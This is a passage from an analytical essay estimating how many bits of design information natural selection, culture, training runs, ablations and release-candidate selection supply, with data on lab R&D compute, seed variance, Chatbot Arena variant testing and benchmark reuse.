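All these figures are tiny compared with the amount of detail in an adult brain. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador estimated how many bits it would take to list the brain's connections. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, so specifying which one a connection leads to takes about 37 bits. With 1,000 connections per neuron, the full list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times as many as the genome can hold. Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck. The genome can't contain a wiring diagram, so it has to contain rules for growing one, such as which types of cell connect to which.

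Measured by stored information, natural selection seems to have done almost nothing. But much of the detail that the genome doesn't specify comes from neither design nor learning. For example, chance alone may determine which of two equivalent neighbours a neuron connects to, with no effect on what the person can do. Zador himself stresses how much the genome achieves despite the bottleneck. A colt can walk within hours of birth and a spider can hunt when it hatches, so short genetic rules account for most of the useful behaviour in these animals. Humans are born far more helpless and depend much more on learning.

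Pope counts about 1.2 billion brain updates for every step of evolution. His rate of two updates a second is only a rough assumption, and an update could store much more or much less than a bit. If the average update stored a thousandth of a bit, a person would still accumulate about 1.2 million bits by the age of 20. That is about five times the most that selection could have added since the split from chimpanzees under the one-bit rule, but less than 1% of the 19 megabytes in the last row of the table. Which process looks larger therefore depends on the disputed speed limit.

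Selection's additions can build up over thousands of generations, while most of what a person learns is lost when they die. But culture preserves some of it, and over short periods culture has clearly done far more than selection. People began farming roughly 10,000 years ago, or 500 generations. Under the one-bit rule, selection could have added 500 bits in that time, which is less than a line of text. Even 600 bits per generation would make only about 38 kilobytes, far less than a large library holds. Writing, mathematics and modern medicine all date from this period, and it is very hard to see how so little genetic information could account for much of them.

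It is less clear why culture took off. Pope's argument about sudden jumps relies on the idea that human abilities rose once people could pass on what they learned. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023) that the history is too poorly understood to justify such confidence. Many other animals learn from each other but have not developed anything like human culture, so a way to pass on learning can't have been enough by itself. Researchers still disagree about what else was needed.

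Kulveit's objection doesn't change the count of updates, but it makes the credit harder to divide. Perhaps a few genetic changes made people better at imitation or language, and knowledge then began to build up faster than each generation lost it. Selection would have supplied very few bits, but there would have been no cumulative culture without them, just as a million-bit message can't get through without its 50-bit password. Selection deserves nearly all the credit for the innate rules that build a human brain, since no other process was available to write them. Its share is harder to determine for what an educated adult can do, because most of that would also vanish without learning and culture.

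### Counting the same computation twice

Judged by compute alone, natural selection seems to have done far more of the design than learning within a lifetime. Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) used several biological quantities to guess how much compute it might take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. Her "lifetime anchor" starts from the computation in one human brain from birth to adulthood. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second for about a billion seconds, or 32 years, this is 10²⁴ operations. Her "evolution anchor" is an estimate of the computation in all animals since the first neurons. It assumes that the animals alive at any one time together perform 10²⁵ operations a second. Over about 10¹⁶ seconds, this is about 10⁴¹ operations, or 10¹⁷ times the total for a single lifetime.

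The evolution anchor includes only computation in the nervous systems of individual living animals, and nothing for mutation, mating or death. When a young monkey learns to find fruit, its brain activity is part of its own learning and also part of the test that determines whether its genes spread. Selection did nearly all the computing that led to humans if we count this activity as evolution's work, but hardly any if we count it as learning and behaviour within a lifetime, because selection itself added only a difference in the number of offspring.

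The ambiguity is easier to see from how little information selection extracts per lifetime. In a population of 10,000, under the one-bit rule, 10,000 lifetimes of brain activity add one bit to the gene pool. At 600 bits per generation, it takes about 17 lifetimes to add one bit. In both cases, nearly all the computation happens within lifetimes, and only a tiny summary of their outcomes reaches the gene pool. Ablations in AI development have the same double role, since gradient descent does almost all the arithmetic but researchers often keep only the scores.

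## How many models, training runs and ablations lie behind a frontier model?

Researchers choose among candidates at three levels: model generations, large training runs and ablations. A generation is the slowest, because a team has to write a recipe, train a model, release it and learn from the result. Some large training runs never lead to a release. Ablations are the smallest and by far the most numerous. The three counts overlap and can't be added together, because a generation can include several large runs, and a large run can depend on hundreds of ablations.

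### Generations

OpenAI's main line of language models reached its sixth whole-number version, GPT-6, in September 2026, eight years after the first. Until GPT-5, each whole-number version used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build a model called GPT-5, and if so, version numbers partly reflect how a training run turned out.

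A broader count includes every model that set a record. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch's table of scores, 18 models beat every earlier model between March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Thirteen came from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and two from Google. Epoch also keeps separate records for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for all other models. The two series together have 23 record-setters. GPT-6 and the other flagships released since then have probably added a few more.

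Some of these records are uncertain because the scores are so close. Claude Fable 5 is 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in that table, with error bars several points wide, but 0.3 points behind it in another edition of Epoch's scores.

The record-setting models also follow one another too quickly for each to have learned from the one before. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but that the median stay at the top since then has been about seven weeks. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of GPT-4.5 took between 90 and 165 days. If a team waited to study the latest record-holder before starting a run of that length, other models would usually have set several new records by the time it finished.

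Counting every release gives a much larger number. Epoch's table lists 42 OpenAI models and dated updates from March 2023 to July 2026, a period with only two new whole-number versions. But many releases share most of their training with another model. When Epoch estimated OpenAI's costs, it assumed that the company had built o1 and its other early reasoning models on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, using 1% to 30% as much compute as the base models had needed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on the same day in November 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

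For a small team, the time between model generations can be short. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide by the developers of the small open model SmolLM3, recommends building a new model every two or three months. It reports that teams that train a model every quarter improve much faster than teams that train one a year.

### Large training runs

Epoch AI has identified 33 models that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, about half of what it estimates GPT-4 took. Eight are from OpenAI, six from Google and five from Anthropic. Another 22 models may also have passed the threshold. The list doesn't count variants of the same base model separately, so it is closer to a count of distinct training runs than a list of releases. But it still includes o1 and o3, which OpenAI probably trained on top of an existing model.

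Many of the estimates are rough. When a company doesn't publish enough details, Epoch often infers the training compute from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Claude 3 Opus is 1.6 × 10²⁵, so an error of that size could put the model below the threshold.

The list stops in mid-2025. Epoch AI's later estimates would add at least GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Epoch separately projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold, by the start of 2027. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. The current industry total is therefore probably between 50 and 150, with perhaps one or two dozen from each of the leading companies.

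These figures leave out failed runs and models that companies trained but never announced. They also miss some strong models that needed less compute. Epoch puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, at 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, although it scores about as well as GPT-5.

### Ablations

*The Smol Training Playbook* explains that teams run so many small experiments because intuition about what will help is often wrong. Adding scientific papers to the training data, for example, can make a small model worse, even though they look like ideal training text. Hugging Face's rule is never to change a working recipe without testing that the change helps. The team tests one change at a time against the current baseline, and any change that helps becomes part of the baseline for the next test. The guide advises against trying every combination of settings, since no team has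 enough time or compute for that.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a typical series of ablations. FineWeb is a large collection of web text, and its developers trained more than 70 models to find out which ways of filtering the text and removing duplicates produced the best models. All the models had the same architecture and hyperparameters, and within each experiment they trained on the same number of tokens, so that only the data differed. To reduce noise, the developers chose benchmarks on which models scored about the same when trained on different random samples of one dataset.

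Other projects report GPU-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran) but not how many models they trained. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which compares training datasets, used about 1.2 million hours on H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Its developers have precise records for 859,000 of these hours, 83% of which went into models with 7 billion parameters. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026), which mostly reuses the same recipes, lists 3,700 GPU-hours for the less compute-intensive of two standard runs at this size. At that rate, the hours recorded for 7-billion-parameter models would be enough for about 190 runs. The real number is presumably lower, because some of the hours went into much longer runs.

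The number of ablations for SmolLM3 can also be estimated from the compute. The final run trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 11 trillion tokens. Most of the ablations trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, according to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), although Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* mentions one that trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Ablations and debugging together took more than 160,000 GPU-hours, which is over half of what the final run used, according to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*.

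The compute for a run is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so half the compute of SmolLM3's final run would be enough for about 370 of the smaller ablations or 55 of the larger ones. Debugging used some of that compute, and the team also restarted a training run after a trillion tokens. It probably ran between a few dozen and a few hundred ablations.

At the other extreme, *Predictable Scale* (2025) describes a grid search of about 3,700 configurations for the best hyperparameters, such as the batch size (how much text the network processes before each change to its weights). The search was meant to produce a formula, known as Step Law, for setting these hyperparameters in other models. The runs averaged about 27 billion tokens each.

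| Project | What the runs tested | Models trained | Size of the runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The FineWeb Datasets* | Filtering of web text | More than 70 | 1.7 billion parameters, 28 to 350 billion tokens | 80,000 |
| *DataComp-LM* | Training datasets | — | 411 million to 7 billion parameters | About 1.2 million |
| *Predictable Scale* | Hyperparameters | About 3,700 | 27 billion tokens on average | Nearly 1 million |
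| *The Smol Training Playbook* | The recipe for SmolLM3 | — | Mostly 1 billion parameters, 45 billion tokens | More than 160,000, with debugging |

None of these is a complete count of the experiments behind one model, because every team inherits results from others. The text in SmolLM3's larger ablation came from FineWeb-Edu, which was derived from FineWeb, so SmolLM3 benefited from the FineWeb ablations as well as its own. The architectures of SmolLM3 and Alibaba's first Qwen models were based on Meta's Llama models, and the architecture of Moonshot's Kimi K2 was based on DeepSeek-V3. According to Hugging Face's guide, thousands of experiments have gone into refining the standard architecture and optimizers, which a team can adopt without repeating those experiments.

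Researchers can use small training runs to plan a very large one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's researchers trained models of various sizes with compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations. They found the best size for each budget and extrapolated the trend to their flagship's budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. This gave a size of 402 billion parameters, and the flagship they trained has 405 billion. They also used the small runs, together with some older models, to predict the flagship's accuracy on benchmarks, which they slightly underestimated. The largest of these small runs used less than a three-thousandth of the flagship's compute, so a hundred runs of that size would have added less than 3% to that compute.

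Closed labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no comparable counts. They may run hundreds of ablations for each model or many thousands. The number of models they release gives little indication of how many ablations they run, but their spending is better evidence.

### How labs divide their research compute

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three companies' spending on research and development (R&D) compute went into the final training runs of released models:

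| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their total spending comes from the documents they published beforehand. Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs themselves. They took the models that each company released in a period starting one quarter later, since companies pay for training some months before a release. For most of these models they converted Epoch's estimates of training compute into dollars:

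cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour.

Peak speed is measured in operations per second, and utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a run achieves. Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining, a lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. For example, 10²⁴ operations on the Nvidia H800, at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, take about 1.1 million GPU-hours and cost about $2.2 million. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities to get a range of answers.

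The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. Its total is based on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the last quarter of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch assumed two years, which would mean OpenAI actually spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024, or $5 billion in all. If the accounts spread the cost over four years, the total would be $7 billion and the final runs' share would fall to about 7%.

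The cost of the final runs is just as uncertain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch assumed a run of 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The run would have cost about $130 million at the lowest of these values and about $1.2 billion, or 24% of the $5 billion total, at the highest.

The final runs' share of MiniMax's spending depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is too low, because the total still includes the research that went into Hailuo. Z.ai's total covers only computing services it bought from other companies, so adding the cost of its own hardware would lower its share. The estimates are good enough to conclude that final runs were a minority of spending at all three companies,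 but not to rank the three confidently.

A dollar spent on research also usually buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run. Chips often sit idle during research while people debug code, restart failed jobs or decide what to run next, whereas companies plan final runs to keep the chips busy. If the rest of OpenAI's R&D had half the utilisation of its final runs, those runs would account for about 17.5% of the operations instead of 9.6%. For them to account for half, utilisation in the rest of R&D would have to be less than a ninth of that in the final runs.

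The other 90% of OpenAI's spending, about $4.5 billion, paid for ablations but also for synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. At $2 per hour, it would have bought about 2.3 billion H100-hours. That is enough for roughly two million ablations like FineWeb's, which took about 1,100 hours each. Two million is only an upper limit, and the true number must be far smaller, but OpenAI had enough compute to run many more tests than any of the open projects did.

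Open projects show a similar pattern, with some variation. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026), on adapting vision models to specialised images such as chest X-rays, reports about 34,700 GPU-hours for the whole project, including failed ideas and early experiments. The final runs took less than 15% of that. SmolLM3's final run took a much larger share, up to two thirds of the GPU-hours spent on the run and experiments combined. This may be because its developers could borrow so much from earlier work.

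Denain and Wu consider a similar explanation for the differences between companies. A company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work, so it should need fewer experiments and spend more of its budget on final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

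### Pope's guess about GPT-4

These figures bear on a guess Pope made in 2023, when almost no data were available. He doubted that OpenAI had used as much compute in total to tune GPT-4's architecture and training process as it used for the final training run. He cited the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI explained that it couldn't do extensive tuning on so large a model. Instead, OpenAI built methods that behaved predictably at different scales, and used models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute to predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance. Matching the final run's compute would take 1,000 to 10,000 tuning runs at those sizes. A team could run that many, but Pope's guess was reasonable given what he knew.

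The later figures suggest that developers spend most of their compute on work other than the final run, contrary to the assumption behind the guess. In Denain and Wu's estimates, the rest of the compute cost more than nine times as much as the final runs at OpenAI, about seven times as much at Z.ai and more than three times as much at MiniMax. OpenAI may have moved further in this direction since. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while projections put OpenAI's total R&D compute spending at about $9 billion in 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's focus on new post-training methods, which require a lot of testing.

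Pope could still be right about GPT-4. OpenAI released it in March 2023, before the period these estimates cover, and may have divided its compute differently then. His guess was only about tuning, whereas the later figures include synthetic data and unreleased models. If final runs took the same 9.6% of spending when OpenAI built GPT-4, tuning would have cost more than the final run only if it made up at least 11% of the rest. That is quite possible, but nobody outside OpenAI has the data to check.

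His larger argument, that AI developers have no untapped gain like the one humans got from culture, doesn't depend on this guess. If OpenAI had put all its 2024 R&D spending into final training runs, it would have spent about ten times as much on them, which is far less than the billionfold gap he saw between brain updates and steps of evolution.

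## How many bits does selection among runs and releases supply?

Selection can improve a line of models only if the candidates differ, the differences carry over to later models, and the team's tests detect them. AI models meet all three conditions to some degree. But chance changes a pretraining run's scores only slightly, and that change usually disappears when developers train the next model from scratch.

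### How much do runs of one recipe differ?

Runs of the same recipe come out differently because a random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices, determines the starting weights and the order of the data. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the seed for the starting weights. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible ending for a short passage, the finished models averaged 70.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. It was 0.87 points on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 1.75 points on HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems.

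Averages over several benchmarks can also be very steady. Three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model with different seeds averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026). In a smaller test described in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers repeated the last tenth of one run on three different sets of data, and the average scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. But Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, found standard deviations as high as 2 points on most tasks for some recipes with 1-billion-parameter models.

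The best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If a team trained the 7-billion-parameter model ten times and kept the best, it would gain about 0.2 points on HellaSwag or 1.3 on ARC Challenge, using ten times the compute. Some of that gain would be luck with the particular questions. The choice of midtraining data in *PRISM* made a much larger difference, so developers have good reason to use their compute to test recipes instead of seeds.

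Models with nearly the same score can still behave differently. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten seeds at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was consistent except in two runs, where the training loss spiked suddenly. But models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a study of an older type of language model, found that gender bias also varied with the pretraining seed. Choosing the run with the best score leaves such traits to chance unless they correlate with the score.

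Fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset, can vary much more between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that, for one fine-tuning recipe, the variation between training runs was roughly twice the benchmark's sampling error, which was about 3.4 points on 1,000 questions. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports that the best of many seeds scored substantially higher than the expected score of a single run, especially on small datasets. Fine-tuning also takes much less compute than pretraining, so it is the stage at which training several candidates and keeping the best makes most sense.

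### What does the next model inherit?

A lucky seed benefits the model trained with it and any release that reuses that model's weights. If developers train the next model from scratch, it doesn't inherit the benefit, except perhaps a little through training data that the earlier model generated or filtered.

Teams reliably pass on their recipes, including code, datasets and hyperparameters, and borrow from each other. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) points out that two well-known image classifiers, ResNet and DenseNet, took their training and testing procedures and their way of varying the training images from AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest. An ablation that leads to a better recipe can therefore improve every later model, while picking the luckiest of several finished runs improves only one.

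### The 27 variants before Llama 4

The best-documented case of choosing among finished candidates comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models by having users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test several variants privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's separate vision leaderboard, for a total of 43.

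Picking one of 27 variants takes log₂ 27, or about 4.8 bits, and picking one of 43 takes 5.4. The best-of-N formula gives a KL divergence of about 3.4 bits for 27 variants.

Arena scores are also noisy. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, but the margins of error were about 20 to 30 points, so luck may explain much of that gap too. If half the variance among Meta's 27 scores was noise, the apparent winner was on average about as good as the best of eight variants measured perfectly, which corresponds to 3 bits of selection.

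The same noise inflates the winner's published score. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect, but their text gives inconsistent sizes for it, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 from 20.

Nobody outside Meta knows how the 27 variants differed. Meta could have learned something useful for its next model if they came from different post-training recipes, but very little if they differed mainly by chance. The choice among them may not have affected the released model at all, because Chatbot Arena didn't guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was the one the public could use.

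### Adding up the bits for one generation

For a whole model generation (here, one major version), we can add the bits from choosing a release candidate to those from choosing a checkpoint and from the ablation results.

Choosing a release candidate supplies 0 bits in the low case, where the team finishes one model and releases it, and 4.8 bits in the high case, where it picks the best of 27 without error.

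A **checkpoint** is a copy of the weights that developers save during training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models on ARC Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints. Picking one of those 30 supplies 4.9 bits, which is the high estimate, while simply using the last checkpoint supplies 0. But 1.7 points is only about 20 questions on this benchmark, and a model picked for that gain probably wouldn't keep all of it on new questions.

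**Ablations.** Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, and then checked how well the small models predicted which datasets were best for models with 1 billion parameters. Models with 150 million parameters picked the better of two datasets about 80% of the time. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, a test that is right with probability p supplies

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits,

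which is 0.28 bits for p = 0.8. If only one proposed change in ten helps, the same test supplies about 0.10 bits.

Real ablations may be less reliable than this. Some of the 25 datasets were very different from each other, whereas a team improving a good recipe often compares two nearly identical versions. The gap in size between an ablation and a frontier model is also far larger. Small benchmarks add noise too. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that models' scores on mathematics problems had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across repeated tests that differed only in the evaluation seed. However, an ablation produces scores on many benchmarks, which can give more information than a yes or no.

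The low case assumes 100 ablations at 0.10 bits each and the high case 10,000 at 0.28.

| Choice | Low case | Bits | High case | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release candidate | One finished model | 0 | Best of 27, no noise | 4.8 |
| Checkpoint | The last one | 0 | Best of 30, no noise | 4.9 |
| Ablations | 100 | 10 | 10,000 | 2,800 |
| Total | | 10 | | About 2,800 |

The range is very wide, almost entirely because of the ablations. Even if OpenAI had spent its entire 2024 research budget on small ablations, the roughly two million runs would have supplied at most about 70 kilobytes at this rate.

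Another reason the high case is probably too high is that it assumes every ablation answers a new question, when many ablations help to answer the same one. The grid search behind Step Law trained about 3,700 models to find one formula. If that formula has five constants and each needs three digits, it holds about 50 bits, so each run would have supplied just over 0.01 bits on average. Teams also ignore some of their results.

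Even the low case exceeds the older limits on natural selection, which were around one bit per generation. But humans have had about 250,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees, and OpenAI has had six whole-number versions. Six versions at 2,800 bits each would add up to about 2 kilobytes.

The count takes the proposed changes as given. Ideas that were never random candidates bring in further information, which no ablation supplied.

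### How long is a recipe?

We can check these figures against the finished recipe, since testing can't have put more information into the recipe than it contains. Arora and Zhang estimated how much information a recipe contains for image classifiers. They wanted to know how far researchers could have overfitted to the ImageNet test images, which thousands of papers had used by then. A model overfits to a test if it scores better on the test's questions than it would on new ones of the same kind.

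"Rip van Winkle's Razor" defines a model's description length as the smallest number of bits that would let an imagined referee reproduce the model's result. The referee has been asleep since the test set was created. This makes the referee "informed", knowing everything that was known about mathematics and machine learning up to that moment, and "unbiased", knowing nothing discovered since.

The description doesn't include the weights. The referee runs the training again from new random starting weights, and the recipe only has to work for most of them. The description can also leave out anything the referee already knows. It can say "train with momentum 0.9" without explaining momentum, because researchers used momentum long before 2012. But it has to spell out batch normalization, because that technique came later and may have become popular partly by doing well on this test.

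Arora and Zhang count English text at either 1 bit per character or 10 bits per word. The first figure is an estimate of how far a good predictor could compress such text. The second assumes a technical vocabulary of 875 words, which requires log₂ 875 ≈ 9.8 bits per word.

For equations and network layouts, they count the bits needed to write down a graph. The graph for the batch normalization equation has 12 nodes, for its variables and operations, joined by 12 arrows. Listing the arrows takes 60 bits and labelling the nodes takes 33, so the whole equation takes roughly 100 bits. The sequence of layers in ResNet-152 takes only 86 bits once its building block is defined, because the network repeats that block many times.

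The totals also depend on whether the referee knows AlexNet. Its developers built it using the 2010 version of the data and wrote their paper before the 2012 contest began, so the 2012 test images may not have influenced their choices.

| Model | Bits if the referee knows AlexNet | Bits if not |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 426 to 556 | 729 to 1,032 |
| DenseNet-264 | 362 to 454 | 741 to 980 |

A short description limits overfitting because at most 2ᵏ recipes can be described in k bits, and probably none of them would do much better on 50,000 test images than on new ones. ResNet-152 had an error rate of 4.49% on the test images. If its recipe is described in 426 bits, its error rate on new images from the same source should be at most 7.39%, at 95% confidence. If the description takes 1,032 bits, the limit is 9.49%.

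These totals cover everything the recipes gained from several years of research by the whole field, including ideas that worked the first time, so selection must have supplied fewer bits. For image classifiers, a few hundred bits seems a reasonable guess for selection, and 2,800 looks too high.

### Does this carry over to language models?

The recipe for a language model is longer because it covers data filters, mixtures, reward functions and several stages of training. If describing it took 2,000 words, the description would contain 20,000 bits at 10 bits per word.

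The data causes a bigger problem for the method. All ImageNet researchers trained on the same images, so the referee already had them. Developers of language models choose their data and often pay people to write examples or compare answers, and the referee couldn't recreate those from a short instruction. Ten thousand examples of 1,000 characters would add about 10 million bits, and most of that information would come from the people who wrote the examples, not from selection among models. The method still gives an upper limit for a language model, but the limit may be so high that we learn little about selection from it.

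Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested the same idea directly, with AI agents in place of human researchers. An agent based on Claude Opus tried out training methods and used a validation set to see which worked. Another instance then summarised the best method in a few tokens, and a new agent tried to reproduce the result from only the summary and the training data. Across eight tasks, the new agent with a 32-token summary came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. Without a summary, it only did as well as the first agent's first attempt.

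One task was to pretrain a small GPT model. The agent made about 30 choices that differed from the defaults, yet a 16-token summary was enough to pass on the result. Performance dropped sharply with an 8-token summary, which left out the batch size and two details of the architecture. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 16 tokens can hold at most about 270 bits.

Bertran and colleagues also limited the first agent's feedback after each training run to whether the new model had beaten the best one so far. This worked as well as giving it full scores, or slightly better, on all eight tasks. With a limit of 50 tests and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers by the seventh improvement, so the tests can have supplied no more than about 24 bits. That is about half a bit per test, the same order of magnitude as the 0.28 bits assumed above.

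But these agents learned about recent optimizers and architectures in their own training, so a few tokens could refer to techniques that took the field years to develop. The result suggests that a short search by an expert adds few bits to what the expert already knows. It doesn't show that the recipe would be short for a Rip van Winkle who didn't know the last decade's research.

### How much do repeated tests leak?

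Some of the information from selection is useful, such as which optimizer works better. The rest concerns accidents of the test, such as which questions it includes. Useful information also improves scores on new questions, so comparing a model's scores on old and new questions shows how much of the apparent progress was accidental.

Even a small leak can matter. Leaving aside the allowance for confidence, the bound used by Bertran and colleagues implies that k bits about the accidents of a test with N questions can inflate a score by at most

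√(k ln 2 / 2N).

On a test of 5,000 questions, 13 bits of selection could be enough to inflate a score by 3 percentage points. In theory, researchers who use each result to design the next model can make a test nearly useless once they have tried more models than the test has questions.

In practice, repeated selection on the same test sets has done much less damage than it could have. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image collections ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell substantially, but the models ranked in almost exactly the same order, and each percentage point gained on the old tests corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new ones. Later models therefore lost less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas they should have lost more if selection had mainly picked up accidents of the old tests. Arora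 and Zhang add that models older than ImageNet showed a comparable drop, which suggests that the new images were harder.

Roelofs and colleagues found much the same in over a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the best model for a dataset. Teams could see their scores on a public leaderboard during the competition, but the final ranking used hidden data. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that the public ranking was a remarkably good guide to the final one. Results are slightly less reassuring for automated hyperparameter tuning, where *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found some overfitting of this kind in about 40% of runs.

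Short recipes are one explanation for these results. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) discusses another, that models trained on the same benchmark tend to make the same predictions, so choosing between them gives little opportunity to fit chance features of the test set. Researchers may also respond only to clear new records and ignore small differences.

That last explanation is weaker for language models, because developers compare them on many tasks at once. A model can set a record on one task or combination of tasks without being the best overall, which gives developers many more records to respond to. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that in the worst case a few criteria are enough to make a test become unreliable much faster as it is reused. They also attacked four real benchmark collections by submitting thousands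 of systems that randomly sent each question to one of two language models, then combining the systems according to the feedback.

In deliberate attacks of up to 32,768 submissions each, the final system led on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials when the leaderboard revealed only new records for the overall score. That share rose to 95% when the leaderboard revealed the task scores of every system that no earlier system had matched or beaten on every task. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same effect.

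Gradient descent can also leak information about a test into a language model, through the training data. Across 20 benchmarks, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found base models (models before post-training) that could reproduce complete test questions with their reference answers. Giving no credit for those questions substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking. Training on data that only resembles the test can also help a great deal. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Choosing among 27 variants supplies at most 4.8 bits about what Arena users like, whereas a training run can learn from all of their prompts.

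## How much do researchers add by foresight?

If a researcher thinks of a better optimizer and it works on the first try, as the team expected, the test adds almost no selection bits. But someone making random edits to the training code might never have found that optimizer. Counting selection bits therefore understates what researchers contribute, because it leaves out the knowledge they used to decide what to try.

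To measure this, we can compare researchers' proposals with blind ones. Let b be the probability that a blind proposal would work at least as well as the change a team accepted, and let s be the share of the team's own proposals that work that well. Then

log₂(1/b) = log₂(1/s) + log₂(s/b).

The left side is the number of design bits in the change, which measures how improbable the change would be under blind search. Testing supplies log₂(1/s) of these bits, called selection bits, and foresight supplies the other log₂(s/b). In the earlier example of ten yes-or-no settings, testing supplied 3 of the 10 design bits and foresight supplied 7. If an idea is certain to work, s = 1 and foresight supplies all the bits.

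A team can find s by logging its experiments. b is much harder to find, because it depends on what the blind proposer chooses from, and hardly anyone runs a blind search on real training recipes.

### How rare are working learning algorithms?

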